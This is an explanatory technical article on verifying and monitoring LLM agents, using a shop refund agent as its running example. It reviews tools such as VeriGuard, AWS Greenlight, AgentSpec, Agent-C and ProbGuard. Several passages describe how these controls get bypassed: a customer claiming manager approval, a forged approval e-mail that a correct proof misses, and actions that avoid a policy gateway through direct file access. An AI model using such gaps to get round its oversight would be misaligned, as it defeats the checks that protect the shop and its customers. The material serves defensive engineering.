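The result would still cover only one plan, and only if the agent follows it. If the order system returns an error at the second step, the agent has to write a new plan, and the shop has to check that too. At 47 seconds per check, an agent that revised its plan after each of 20 steps would spend about 16 minutes waiting.

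### The workflow around the language model

Developers often define the main steps themselves and let the language model decide only what to do within a step or which step comes next. This workflow exists before the agent receives its first request, so they can verify it once for all requests.

*Agentproof* extracts the graph of steps from programs written with any of four common toolkits: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. It labels each step by type, such as a language-model call, a tool, a human decision or a router, which chooses between branches. Users don't have to write a separate model, as they would for the checker Spin, where modeling one eight-step e-mail workflow took about 60 lines.

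Agentproof first checks the graph's structure for faults. In the e-mail workflow, a developer added a step that drafts replies to ordinary messages but forgot to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent messages still went out, so a test with only urgent messages would have missed the fault. Agentproof finds the dead end and returns the path that leads to it.

It also checks rules about the order of steps, using the same kind of automaton and product search used to check C1 on the refund plan.

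Both checks are fast because they cover every choice open to the language model without predicting which one it will make. Suppose a language model reads a refund claim and a router then sends the claim to a human, to the payment tool or to a refusal. The claim could contain any text, and the model may have billions of parameters, but the checker only has to follow the graph's three arrows. As with the refund plan, a positive result holds whatever the model chooses, even if an attacker has misled it, as long as the software follows only the arrows in the graph.

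The six structural checks took 104.7 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps. This time excludes checking rules about order, and the largest product in the tests of those rules had only 24 states. Larger products should still be quick to search. For example, a rule whose automaton has three states would give at most 15,000 pairs for the 5,000-step graph.

Free branches can cause false alarms. Suppose one router marks refunds above 500 dollars, and a later router sends marked refunds to a human and the rest straight to payment. Every large refund therefore reaches a human. But the graph doesn't record the mark, so the checker also follows a path on which a large refund skips the human. It then reports a violation that can't actually happen. The developers could remove the false alarm by adding the mark to the graph, but the graph would then have more states. The Agentproof paper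 does not measure how often these false alarms occur.

They tested the software on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 steps each:

| Finding | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 |
| No path to the end of the workflow | 1 |
| Wrongly labelled branches at a router | 1 |
| Tool step that names no tool | 1 |
| No human step, when the check requires one | 10 |

Five of the 18 workflows (28 per cent) had a structural defect, and ten (56 per cent) had no human step. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so these rates do not measure how common such defects are in real agents. They also concede that some of the ten workflows may not need a human. More usefully, the search of the product found that one workflow lacked a review after an e-mail draft, a defect that ten random runs of that workflow had not exposed.

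The rule language has a weakness that matters for refunds. The automaton for one of its seven forms, "a -> F b", reports a violation only if a happens a second time with no b in between, although the form looks like a response constraint. The researchers' rule for approving software releases is "deploy -> F approve". An agent that deploys once satisfies this rule whether approval comes afterwards or never comes.

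None of the seven forms expresses C1 directly. A separate check comes closer by removing all human steps from the graph and testing whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool, such as payment. If the agent can't, every path to a payment passes through at least one human step. But one early approval could still cover several later payments, as with the formula that forbids payment only before the first approval.

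The software also has to recognise which steps a human performs. For LangGraph, it looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so it misclassifies a step called "manager_approval" as a language-model call and raises a false alarm. It would also classify a step called "humanize_reply" as human, even if a language model was rewriting a message in a friendlier tone, and this could hide a missing approval. The researchers plan to use LangGraph's own markers for human interruptions instead.

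Some agents have hardly any workflow to check. For example, a language model may run in a loop and call any of ten tools at each step. The workflow graph then permits every order of tool calls, so the checker will report a violation of almost any rule about order. The report is correct, but it helps the developers only if they restrict what the agent can do.

### Code that decides which actions to allow

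A small program can restrict an agent by allowing or blocking each action before the agent takes it. Engineers can verify this program in advance, even if they know nothing about the agent's future plans.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the program in Python from a rule in ordinary language. The model also writes a contract, which states what must be true before and after the program runs. The system asks the user about ambiguities in the rule and tests the program. Then Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the program fulfils its contract. If the proof fails, the model revises the program and Nagini checks it again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

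For the refund agent, the program could be:

```
allow(action, approved):
    return (action is not "pay") or approved
```

The contract requires "approved" to be true whenever the action is "pay" and the program returns true. When the action is "pay", the first half of the condition is false, so the program can return true only if "approved" is true. This short proof covers every possible input. A limit on the refund amount would be just as easy to verify, even though there are infinitely many amounts a customer could request.

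But in VeriGuard, a language model fills in values such as "approved" while the agent is working, based on the agent's instructions, output and other available information. If a customer writes "your manager has already approved this", the language model may set "approved" to true. The program then allows the payment, as its contract requires. The shop could prevent this by taking the value from its own approval records, which the customer can't edit.

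Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks that try to make agents misuse their tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's language model, 51.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. With VeriGuard, the agent completed 63.3 per cent of its tasks, compared with 42.1 per cent when under attack and undefended.

These results do not show that the proof stopped the attacks. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged directly whether each action broke the rules, also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40.2 per cent of its tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification. A proof might still prevent rare errors that the benchmark did not contain.

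In a second test, VeriGuard had to stop web agents from taking actions that were forbidden to particular users. It caught 99 per cent of these actions with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them with GPT-4.1. A correct proof can't prevent such misses if the contract is wrong or a language model fills in the wrong values. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to confirm that the contract matches the rule's intended meaning.

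### AWS Greenlight and rules for tool calls

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells similar protection, with the limits written as rules instead of programs. Its agents reach their tools through a gateway that blocks every call unless a rule permits it. One of Amazon's example rules blocks refunds above 1,000 dollars. AWS argues that this approach can scale only if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

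They usually are, because a checker can treat the rules as a single formula about a tool call. Suppose one rule permits refunds up to 1,000 dollars and another permits any refund to a loyal customer. To check whether the agent could ever refund more than 1,000 dollars, a solver searches for a refund above that amount that some rule permits. It finds a 5,000-dollar refund requested by a loyal customer. If it found nothing, the limit would hold for every possible call, and the solver would have needed no information about the agent's plan.

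According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documentation, the service uses automated reasoning to find rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. This analysis checks the rules, not the agent's work as a whole.

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight. A language model drafts an agent's rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the company can see which scenarios and recorded calls the new rules would block.

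Greenlight also searches combinations of tool calls, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. It returns either a counterexample or a proof that no combination in the model breaks the rule. Combinations matter because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read customer files and send e-mails can leak the files.

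Greenlight's proof applies only to the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, as Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president responsible for the service, told Computertrends. AWS chief executive Matt Garman overstated this at the launch when he claimed, as ITWeb reported, that the mathematics leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics plan to use Greenlight, but that does not show how well it works.

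Rules about the order of an agent's actions are particularly hard to verify in advance. AWS's language for such rules, Dogwood, lets a rule depend on what the agent did earlier. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. But InfoQ (2026) reported in August that such conditions do not work with the automated reasoning tools for Cedar, the simpler language on which Dogwood is based. A shop could therefore enforce C1 with a Dogwood rule but could not use those tools to analyse the rule before the agent runs. It is unclear whether Greenlight removes this restriction.

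The shop may be able to avoid the problem by storing each approval in the order record. The rule then becomes "permit a payment if the order is marked as approved", which depends only on the current call and the record. Someone still has to make sure that only a real approval can set the mark, and that each payment clears it so the agent can't pay twice on one approval.

A proof about the rules also doesn't cover actions that bypass them. Greenlight can enforce its rules in Strands Box, a closed environment in which the agent runs. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) notes that if a developer gives the agent direct access to a file, reading or changing that file doesn't trigger the rules. Marc Brooker of AWS also warns that the environment contains a lot of complex code, and a bug in it could let an agent get around a rule.

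### Which of the three should a shop verify?

The right choice depends mainly on how much the shop knows before the agent starts work.

| | Written plan | Workflow | Limits on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop must know in advance | Every action in the plan, with its preconditions and effects | Every step and every possible next step | The rules, and the facts on which each decision depends |
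| Main cost | A translation and a check for each plan, about 47 seconds with GPT-5 | Well under a second of computing, plus time to sort out false alarms | Writing and reviewing the rules, plus a short check before every action |
| When to verify again | Whenever the agent changes its plan | Whenever developers change the workflow | Whenever the rules, or the tools they refer to, change |
| What a positive result covers | One plan, if the translation is right and the agent follows it | Every run, whatever the language model chooses | Every action that passes through the check, whatever the plan |
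| Can it prove C1? | Yes | Yes, if the rule language can express it | Yes, if the record of approvals is reliable |
| Can it prove C2? | Yes, for that plan | Only if no loop can delay the answer forever | No |

The last row concerns C2, the rule that every request eventually leads to a payment or a refusal. Limits can't guarantee this because they only block actions. An agent that does nothing obeys every limit, but the customer never gets an answer. Agentproof's structural checks confirm only that the agent can reach the end of the workflow from every step, which is also true of the refund plan with endless rechecks.

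For an agent that chooses one step at a time, limits are usually the best place to start, since they are the only one of the three that requires neither a finished plan nor a fixed workflow. They can also make the workflow easier to verify. The graph of a language model in a loop with ten tools allows a payment at any time, so C1 fails. If a verified rule blocks every payment without an approval on record, engineers can delete those payments from the graph, and C1 holds. To satisfy C2 as well, they could add ordinary code outside the language model that counts the agent's steps and refuses the claim if the agent has not settled it after, say, 20.

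## What can be checked while the agent is running?

A runtime monitor is a program that checks an agent's actions as they happen, so it has to follow only the course of events that actually occurs. Twenty refund plans running side by side have about 1.1 trillion combined states, but they are in only one of those states at any moment. To check C1, the ban on paying before approval, a monitor stores one small number for each plan and updates it after every action. It needs no model of the plan, so it also works for an agent that plans only one step at a time.

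However, a positive result covers only the actions taken so far. If the plan contains an error, the shop doesn't find out until an agent is about to act on it, perhaps halfway through a customer's request.

### A monitor for C1

The three-state automaton that detected violations of C1 in the product search can serve as the monitor without any change. State 1 means that there has been a request since the last approval, and state 2 means a violation. Suppose the agent tries these eight actions:

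| Action | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| request | 0 | 1 |
| refuse | 1 | 1 |
| request | 1 | 1 |
| approve | 1 | 0 |
| pay | 0 | 0 |
| close | 0 | 0 |
| request | 0 | 1 |
| pay | 1 | 2 |

The last action breaks C1. A monitor that only reads a log reports the payment after the money has been sent. If the monitor sits between the agent and the payment tool, it can look up the next state before the call goes through and block the payment. The automaton then stays in state 1, and the agent has to do something else.

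Each lookup takes the same time no matter how long the agent has been running, because the state number records everything about the past that matters to C1.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to European data-protection law. Its software turns an agent's messages and tool calls into a sequence of events, labels each with the kind of data involved and the purpose of using it, and then monitors the sequence. The monitor relies on these labels, so if the software fails to label a message as containing health data, the monitor will miss the disclosure.

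### Why C2 needs a deadline

Rule C2 requires the agent to eventually pay or refuse every claim. A monitor can never report a violation of C2, because the agent may still answer a claim however long the customer has waited. It can't confirm that the agent satisfies C2 either, because the next claim may go unanswered.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that evaluates every rule after each event. If a rule is violated, the monitor pauses the agent, undoes the action or alerts a person. If a rule's verdict is still open, the monitor adds one to that rule's counter. Setting a limit on the counter turns a response constraint into a safety constraint.

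Suppose the shop requires a payment or a refusal within three actions of each request. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a countdown for rules of this kind. In the shop's version, a request sets the counter to 3, and every later action other than pay or refuse lowers it by one. Paying or refusing switches the counter off, and reaching 0 is a violation. In the original refund plan, which allowed rechecks, two sequences would give these results:

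| Actions | Counter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| request, recheck, approve, pay | 3, 2, 1, off | deadline met |
| request, recheck, recheck, recheck | 3, 2, 1, 0 | violation |

The new rule is stricter than C2, which would allow a refusal after the third recheck. But it misses an agent that hangs while waiting for a database, because the agent takes no more actions and the counter stops. The shop also needs a timer that sends the monitor an event at regular intervals.

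### Monitors and shields

A monitor that examines only the next action can allow an action that makes it impossible for the agent to follow its rules later. Suppose the refund account holds 100 dollars, no more money is coming in, and one customer has requested a refund of 60 dollars and another a refund of 80. The agent must never overdraw the account, and it must pay every approved claim within three actions.

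The agent approves the first claim and then tries to approve the second. Approving it breaks neither rule, so the monitor allows it. But the agent now owes 140 dollars and has only 100. After paying either claim, it must overdraw the account or miss the deadline for the other.

A shield would have blocked the second approval. It is a table, computed in advance, of the actions that are safe in each state. The computation works backwards from the violations:

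1. Mark every state that breaks a rule.
2. Mark every state in which each action open to the agent could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no new states to mark.

While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. In the example, the computation first marks two states, one where the agent owes 80 dollars and has 40 left, and one where it owes 60 and has 20 left. It then marks the state with both claims approved, because every action there leads to a marked state. The state with only the first claim approved stays unmarked, since the agent can pay that claim and refuse the other. An agent that starts in an unmarked state therefore always has at least one permitted action, which an ordinary monitor can't guarantee.

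Like model checking, computing the shield takes a lot of computation, because the table has to cover every state that the agent and its surroundings might reach. For the twenty refund plans that share an account, that could be 221 trillion states. The shop also still needs an accurate model. If the model leaves out a bank fee, the shield may let the agent into a trap. Searching only a few steps ahead of the current state takes less computation, but it misses longer traps.

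### AgentSpec: checks in milliseconds

Most monitors for language-model agents examine only the next action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider.

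The researchers tested the rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, at rates of up to 79 per cent, depending on the category. The rules reduced the rate to zero in all ten categories, but also slightly lowered the robot's success on safe tasks, from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent.

Checking the conditions took 1.11 milliseconds on average for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds, and 2.83 milliseconds for a programming agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds. These times exclude the response, which can take much longer if a user has to answer or a language model has to run again.

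The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs (79 per cent) that the programming agent tried to run during the tests. The paper reports over 90 per cent, but that figure appears to exclude two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code that the test requested. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would catch new kinds of risk.

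Rules written by OpenAI's language model o1 prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the handwritten rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

### Agent-C: replacing a forbidden action

Some rules about the sequence of actions also depend on data. In the customer-service tests of Kamath and colleagues, the agent may open an order record only after a customer lookup has returned that order's owner. A simple automaton would need separate states for different customers. Their system, Agent-C, instead keeps a log of every tool call with its inputs and results, and passes it to Z3, a solver for logical formulas that can contain numbers and text. Before each new call, Z3 checks whether the log, with that call added, can be continued in a way that satisfies all the rules.

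This looks further ahead than checking only the next action, but it is not a full shield. Agent-C has no description of how tools change the data, so in the two-claims example it could assume that the account will somehow contain enough money later.

Agent-C handles response constraints with a marker for the end of a session. An unanswered request doesn't block anything while the session continues, but the agent can't end the session normally until it has answered the request. The session can still end with an error, so the guarantee covers only sessions that end normally.

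If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the language model generate another. With an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and make the same choice less likely. With a closed model, it has to ask for a whole new answer. After too many failed attempts, it records an error and the agent continues.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated conversations with customers of a shop and an airline. In the table, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

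| Language model | Setting | Obeyed the rules without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.04% | 76.52% | 80.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.00% | 42.00% | 43.54% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.88% | 71.01% | 73.62% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.33% | 38.00% | 42.84% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.69% | 25.52% | 53.31% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.33% | 17.33% | 35.83% |
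| Qwen3-8B | Shop | 23.48% | 11.30% | 42.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 34.67% | 12.00% | 39.27% |

With Agent-C, the agents followed the rules in every run and did no harm in the simulated attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without protection did harm in 29 per cent of the attacks on the shop.

When a solver enforces the rules, we should expect the agent to follow them perfectly, but that doesn't show that the rules are right. For example, the shop's policy allows a refund to a gift card only if the customer already has the card, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". The refund tool may still block a refund that the formula wrongly accepts.

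Tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 333 seconds without protection, 409 with AgentSpec, and 480 with Agent-C. AgentSpec's checks take only milliseconds, so most of its extra time probably comes from what the agent does after AgentSpec blocks an action.

### ProbGuard: estimating the risk ahead

Some violations develop slowly. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot is at the front door after nine minutes, it may be too late to intervene.

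The ProbGuard system learns a Markov chain from past runs of the same task. Each state is a combination of yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard calculates the transition probabilities by counting how often one state followed another in 30 runs. While the robot works, ProbGuard estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's instructions.

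| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at a threshold of 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the robot finished only about one task in ten. Warnings were a better compromise, though about one run in seven was still unsafe.

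Calculating the probabilities took 430 milliseconds per decision, so the researchers calculated them in advance for every state. This cut the delay to less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states. The result resembles a shield, and the researchers describe their work as an extension of shields for programs that learn by trial and error. It needs much less computation than a shield because the chain has few states and comes from observed runs, but it can be wrong about situations that those runs did not include.

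Thirty runs are also too few for a guarantee. The household tests would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to give 95 per cent confidence that their estimates were within 0.1 of the true probabilities. If the shop replaced its language model, it would have to collect new runs, because the new model may behave differently.

Tests with driving software show how hard it can be to choose a threshold. At 0.3 there were no false alarms on safe drives, but the false-alarm rate was 75 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7. Even at 0.3, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario.

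The programs that supply a monitor with facts can also introduce uncertainty. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 per cent of messages that contain personal data, and a message gets out only if both miss it. One such message in 10,000 gets out if the detectors' errors are independent, but one in 100 does if they both miss the same messages. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and this limit holds however the errors are related.

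*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) mentions AgentGuard as another system that verifies agents at run time. It concludes that most monitoring work provides only local safeguards. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

### Does blocking bad actions lead to good results?

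An agent can obey a monitor and still fail to do what the customer asked. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on τ-bench with two small open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared a plain agent with one that planned each action and had a verifier check the action against the written policy before it took effect. The agent could revise a rejected action. The third proposal in a row went through even if the verifier rejected it, though this was rare.

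The verifier blocked up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly.

| Language model | Setting | Completed without verifier | Completed safely without verifier | Completed with verifier | Completed safely with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
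| GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues explain that the agents rarely found a compliant alternative after being blocked. With the extra planning and checking, the agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

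The table does not show that blocking caused failures in tasks that would otherwise have gone well. Without the verifier, the safe success rate was already only 0 to 2.6 per cent. In the runs with a verifier, agents failed most tasks even when it blocked nothing. They completed 21.3 per cent of the tasks that had neither rejections nor technical errors, 18.7 per cent of those with only rejections, and 7.7 per cent of those with both.

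The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, so it was not a formal monitor either. Nearly every task that GPT-OSS-20B completed contained a violation, so the verifier must have let through many actions that the researchers counted as violations in their later audit.

Agent-C had the opposite result on the same benchmark. Success rose when it replaced a forbidden call with a permitted one. Small model size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both language models that Sah and colleagues tested. But the two studies used different simulated customers and different definitions of a violation, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

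The experiments by Kamath and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because they tried several kinds of protection on the same tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-32B in the shop:

| Protection | Obeyed the rules | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.69% | 25.52% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 77.10% | 9.57% |
| AgentSpec, which rejects calls that break a formal rule | 84.06% | 37.39% |
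| Agent-C, which replaces them | 100.00% | 53.31% |

Rejecting calls lowered the success rate when a language model judged them and raised it when formal rules did, so the accuracy of the check seems to matter as well as what happens after a call is blocked. Replacing calls was not always better, since AgentSpec succeeded slightly more often than Agent-C on the airline tasks with the same language model. Some of the improvement may come from how success is defined. Completing a task by breaking a rule counts as a failure, so preventing the violation can turn that failure into a success.

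*TACT-Bench* (2026) also found that agents can recover after a call is blocked. One of its monitors, Tool-Guard, blocked 7.1 per cent of the calls it checked, and 91.7 per cent of the conversations with a block still ended in the correct safe state. Most of these blocks occurred in simulated attacks, where the agent may only have to change nothing, which is easier than completing a customer's request. A stricter monitor approved none of the authorised calls in 101 harmless conversations, and 100 of those conversations failed.

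Dantas and colleagues give Sah and colleagues' finding their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it. Repeating the test with a formal monitor and larger language models would be particularly useful.

A shop can make recovery easier by having the monitor report the missing step. In one of the airline conversations, the verifier rejected a change to a booking and reported that the agent had not confirmed the customer's identity. The agent then asked for a passport number or an e-mail address and postcode, and completed the task safely. The monitor for C1 could give similar advice automatically, because whenever it blocks a payment, its automaton shows that an approval is missing. But the agent might then approve every claim just so it can pay it, and the monitor would report no violation.

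## What can a proof about a plan not guarantee?

A proof of C1 shows that in the model of the refund plan, the agent never pays before an approval. The shop can still lose money if its software, staff or customers do something the model leaves out.

### How a forged message gets past a correct proof

In the model, "approve" is only a label on an arrow, but in the shop's software some event has to trigger it. Suppose managers approve claims by e-mail, and the agent takes the approve action whenever it receives a message that seems to come from a manager. A customer sends a request, followed by a forged approval. The agent's actions are request, approve, pay, close, and the customer gets money that no manager agreed to pay. The plan permits this sequence and it satisfies C1, so the model checker made no mistake and the monitor for C1 raises no alarm.

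To expose the problem, the model has to separate the manager's decision from the agent's reaction to a message. Let "signoff" mean that a manager really approves the claim. The shop then needs a stricter rule:

C3 = □(request → (signoff V ¬pay))

If approve can happen without a signoff, the checker returns the counterexample "request, approve, pay". C3 follows from C1 only with an extra assumption:

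□(request → (signoff V ¬approve))

This means that after any request, the agent doesn't approve it until a manager has signed off. The shop can make the assumption more reliable by giving managers a secret key for signing approvals and having the software check each signature. The signature must cover the request number, or a customer could reuse an old approval. An attacker would then have to steal a key or trick a manager into signing, which is harder than forging an e-mail but not impossible.

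In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher and colleagues verify only an agent's choices, partly because no model of the real world can be exact and partly because we judge people in a similar way. By that standard, the wrong payment is an accident, because the refund agent believed a manager had approved the claim. This judgment helps to establish what went wrong but doesn't recover the money.

### Five assumptions

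The forged message violates the assumption that the agent's inputs are true. A proof about a plan depends on at least four others.

| Assumption | How it can fail | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The software does what the model describes | The payment service answers slowly, and a software library sends the same payment again | Number each payment and have the service ignore repeats |
| The surroundings behave as the model assumes | A second request arrives during CHECKING, and the agent applies the first customer's approval to it | Hold new requests in a queue until the agent is back in READY |
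| The agent's inputs are true | A customer forges an approval | Require a signature |
| The constraint expresses what the shop meant | C1 allows two payments after one approval | Show staff some sequences that the formula allows and forbids |
| The checker is correct | A bug makes the search skip a reachable state | Have a small, separate program check a certificate |

Even a proof about the agent's actual code doesn't cover everything beneath that code. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), warns that compilers can introduce bugs and that hardware can open further ways to attack. ARIA wants proofs to extend to these lower layers, but often nobody has yet written an exact description of how the hardware behaves.

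In the same call, ARIA offers money for a red team to attack software whose security properties have machine-checked proofs. Its reasons are that the specification may be incomplete, the developers may have overlooked a type of attack, and the parts they trust may fail in use. The call is not aimed at preventing social engineering, such as the forged approval, or attacks through misconfigured systems and compromised suppliers. According to ARIA, 30 to 40 per cent of cyberattack costs don't depend on phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers. If that is right, even perfect proofs about software would leave more than half of the costs in place.

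### When the surroundings change

An assumption that was true when the plan was proved correct can later become false, even if the plan hasn't changed. Costantini (2020) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, or for open systems that other agents can join and leave, because nobody can predict every event the agent will encounter.

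A tool that keeps working but behaves differently is more dangerous than one that stops working. Suppose a new version of the order system pays the customer as soon as the agent approves a claim. The agent then pays again, because the plan has a pay action after every approval. C1 still holds in the model, and the agent's log looks normal. If the new version had renamed the approve call instead, the next claim would have failed with an error and someone would have investigated.

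When a provider replaces the language model behind the agent, the proof of C1 still holds as long as other software restricts the agent to the plan's arrows, but results that rest on measured behaviour may no longer hold. In the earlier probabilistic example, the risk of a wrong payment was 0.000625 per request. Suppose the new model asks for another check 60 per cent of the time instead of 20. Each check still leads to a wrong payment with probability 0.0005, but the risk per request rises to 0.0005 / 0.4 = 0.00125, which is above the shop's limit of 0.001.

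New users can have the same effect. If the shop starts selling to businesses whose claims are harder to settle, the agent will need more checks even with the old language model. Business customers may also send several requests at once, which the refund plan can't handle without a queue.

A new law does not invalidate the proofs. If the law requires a human to review every refusal, the agent still satisfies C1 and C2, but it breaks the law each time it refuses a claim on its own. Monitors for the old constraints will not detect these violations.

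### Recording and monitoring the assumptions

The shop can make such lapses visible by storing a list of assumptions with each proof and deciding how to check each one.

| Recorded assumption | What depends on it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a claim does not move money | Protection against double payment | Compare payments with the bank statement every day |
| New requests wait until the agent is in READY | C1 and C2 | Report any request that reaches the agent in another state |
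| About 20 per cent of checks lead to another check | The risk limit of 0.001 | Count the repeats in the last 100 checks |
| A manager signed off every approved claim | C3 | Compare approvals with the managers' own records every night |
| The law requires nothing beyond the shop's current rules | Whether the proofs are still sufficient | A named person reviews the rules every three months |

The third check is quick because repeats are common. In 100 checks, the old language model would repeat about 20 and the hesitant one about 60, so an alarm at 35 repeats would rarely be false and would almost never miss the change. The shop would take much longer to notice that the probability of a wrong payment had doubled from 0.0005 to 0.001. In 2,000 checks, it would expect one wrong payment at the old rate and two at the new one, too small a difference to tell the rates apart. It would also have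 to find out which payments were wrong.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA's research programme, includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment. Such a monitor would miss the forged approval if it received only the agent's log, because the logged sequence "request, approve, pay, close" matches the model's prediction. The fourth check therefore uses the managers' own records.

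Someone must also decide in advance what happens after an alarm. In Costantini's method, a rule can include a countermeasure, such as replacing a faulty component. The refund agent could send every payment to a human until engineers repair the assumption or prove the constraint without it.

### Perception contracts

A robot or vehicle can't avoid errors in its inputs, because cameras and the neural networks that interpret them are never exact. So the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his colleagues include the error in the proof. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with a speedometer that may be off by up to 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the limit will never speed.

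*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the formal version. The paper starts with a set of safe positions that the vehicle should never leave. A perception contract replaces the neural network in the proof with a range of possible outputs, and it has to meet two conditions:

- The range contains every output the real network can produce, at least in some specified part of the environment.
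- The vehicle stays in the safe set whichever output from the range its controller receives.

Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. At each step it corrects half of its estimated offset, while wind and bends can push it up to 0.3 metres sideways. If the estimate is wrong by at most *e* metres, the new offset is at most

0.5 × 1 + 0.5*e* + 0.3

The new offset is no more than 1 metre if the estimate's error, *e*, is at most 0.4 metres. The contract is therefore "the estimate is within 0.4 metres of the truth". The proof uses induction over the car's steps and doesn't require analysing the network's millions of weights. If fog raises the error to 0.5 metres, the new offset could be 1.05 metres and the proof no longer applies.

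Engineers still have to show that the network satisfies the contract. Mitra told Nautilus that this part of the guarantee is statistical. Conformal prediction is one way to bound the network's error, using errors measured in tests. If engineers sort 99 measured errors from smallest to largest, the next error has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th, provided that it arises under the same conditions as the tests. But a car that makes 100 estimates could then exceed the bound about five times. To reduce the chance to one in 10,000 per estimate, the engineers need at least 9,999 measurements, and the resulting bound still wouldn't be guaranteed to hold in fog if all the tests took place in clear weather.

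*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the error often depends on the state of the vehicle. Using separate bounds for different states can let a proof succeed where a single bound fails. Suppose the error in the example can reach 0.6 metres when the car is within half a metre of the centre, but only 0.4 metres further out. A single bound of 0.6 fails because the offset could grow to 1.1 metres. With two bounds, the proof succeeds because a car near the centre ends up at most 0.85 metres from it, and a car further out at most 1 metre.

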